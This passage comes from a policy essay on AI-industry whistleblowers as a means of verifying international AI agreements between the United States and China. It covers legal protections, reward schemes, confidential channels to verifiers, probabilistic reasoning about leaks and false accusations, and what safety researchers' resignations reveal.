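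A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would set a lower bar, protecting AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill and extending them to contractors. But in September *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections.

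Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers who see such a case may keep quiet, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

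The fraud research suggests that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing more than job protections do. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the 2009 study collected an average of $46.7 million. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the job protections Congress introduced after Enron had any effect. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

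Another American scheme, a Justice Department programme launched in 2024, encourages companies to report themselves. A company that does so within 120 days of an internal complaint can usually expect to avoid prosecution if it meets certain other conditions, even if the employee who complained went to the department first (Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026)). A notification agreement could similarly require the receiving state to treat an incorrect notification as a mistake if the other state corrected it within 120 days of an official or engineer raising the alarm.

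However, all these laws mainly help the home government. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes reports to an employer, to a public authority and to the public. Only a public report is sure to reach a foreign rival. If an engineer warns Washington about an undeclared accident, that could prevent Washington from failing to notify Beijing because it didn't know. But if Washington then decides to say nothing, the warning doesn't help Beijing.

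### A channel to the other side

Some proposals would let insiders report to an international verifier or to the other state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three use devices in or around the chips, and the others rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reports, so that an engineer could reveal a violation without giving away the model's design.

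Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start with little preparation, whereas the technical methods still need substantial research. They say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews could reveal contradictions between coworkers' accounts, but a well-rehearsed team might keep its accounts consistent.

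The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, gives insiders a larger role. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and some research into better algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a new algorithm with little equipment, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research ban. It also lists whistleblowers as one way to find hidden chips.

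The authorities will suspect any engineer they see contacting a foreign verifier. To avoid this, each state could send a random selection of its AI staff abroad every year to meet a joint verifier in private. Everyone selected would have to go, so the trip would not reveal who had talked. Anyone who reported a violation could ask for asylum, which would have to cover close relatives because the home government could punish those left behind. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 set a precedent in 2002 by giving weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and to help their families travel.

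The United States and China would both have strong reasons to refuse. The same meeting would let the rival recruit spies or learn trade secrets, and either government might treat a reward from abroad as payment for espionage. A jointly funded reward, paid only after inspectors confirmed a violation, would be easier to defend. Even so, the two governments are unlikely to accept such visits while their incident channel includes no inspections.

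### Unequal freedom and doubtful claims

AI employees in the United States can talk to a large independent press, and several have done so. AI employees in China face censorship and a government that can treat business information as a state secret. Company policies differ less clearly by country. AIWI cites a January 2026 assessment of whether companies publicly state that confidentiality agreements do not prevent safety warnings. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero, as did Meta and xAI.

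Suppose 200 people in each country know about a concealed training run. Each American has a 0.2 per cent chance of talking per year, the rate used earlier, and each Chinese insider is a tenth as likely to talk. If each government initially puts the chance that the other is hiding a run at 30 per cent, three years without a leak would lower Beijing's estimate to 11 per cent but Washington's only to 28. The agreement would expose American lies sooner and give the American government less reassurance. Washington could reasonably ask for more technical evidence in return, such as sealed records of each training run.

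Leaks can also be false. If insiders accused one in three states that were hiding a run and one in 20 that were not, a single uncorroborated accusation would raise the estimated probability that a state was hiding one from 30 to 74 per cent. If false accusations were three times as common, the probability would rise only to 49 per cent. Rewards and asylum could make false accusations more common by giving people a reason to invent a story. Before the 2003 war, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories that the United States used to argue for the invasion.

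An intelligence service could plant an informant. A state that had sent a false notification might supply an apparent defector to confirm it, or one whose accusation would soon be discredited, so that nobody would believe the next person to come forward.

A state that receives an insider's testimony would do better to use it as a guide to where to look. An American tip led inspectors to Iraq's uranium equipment in 1991, and the photographs they took there mattered more than the source of the tip. If a developer had forged part of a sealed training record, an insider could name the week, and inspectors could repeat that part of the training instead of choosing intervals at random. But such a precise request may reveal the source, so the state might have to choose between confronting its rival and protecting someone who could warn it again.

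Governments and companies also respond to leaks by restricting what people know. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that searches internal messages and email to identify employees who had access to leaked information. Cutting the number of people who know a secret from 200 to 20 would increase the average time to a leak from two and a half years to 25. A project with so few people would normally progress more slowly, but this drawback will shrink if AI agents take over more of the work.

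### Departures without an explanation

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes the resignation as part of a wave of departures from AI companies and mentions that Sharma planned to write poetry.

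A foreign government could learn very little about any concealed event from such a letter, because safety researchers also leave for better jobs, or because they disagree with their managers or object to the company's plans. If a prominent safety researcher has a 60 per cent chance of leaving within six months when the company has nothing to hide, and a 75 per cent chance when it has something to hide, one departure would raise the government's suspicion of concealment from 30 to 35 per cent.

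When people leave without saying why, their silence is little evidence that they saw something alarming, because confidentiality agreements bind them whether or not they did. Kokotajlo remained under one after refusing to sign the exit agreement. A departure that costs somebody a fortune is stronger evidence of conviction, but not necessarily of a secret. Kokotajlo said he gave up his shares to keep the freedom to criticise OpenAI later, and that he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet".
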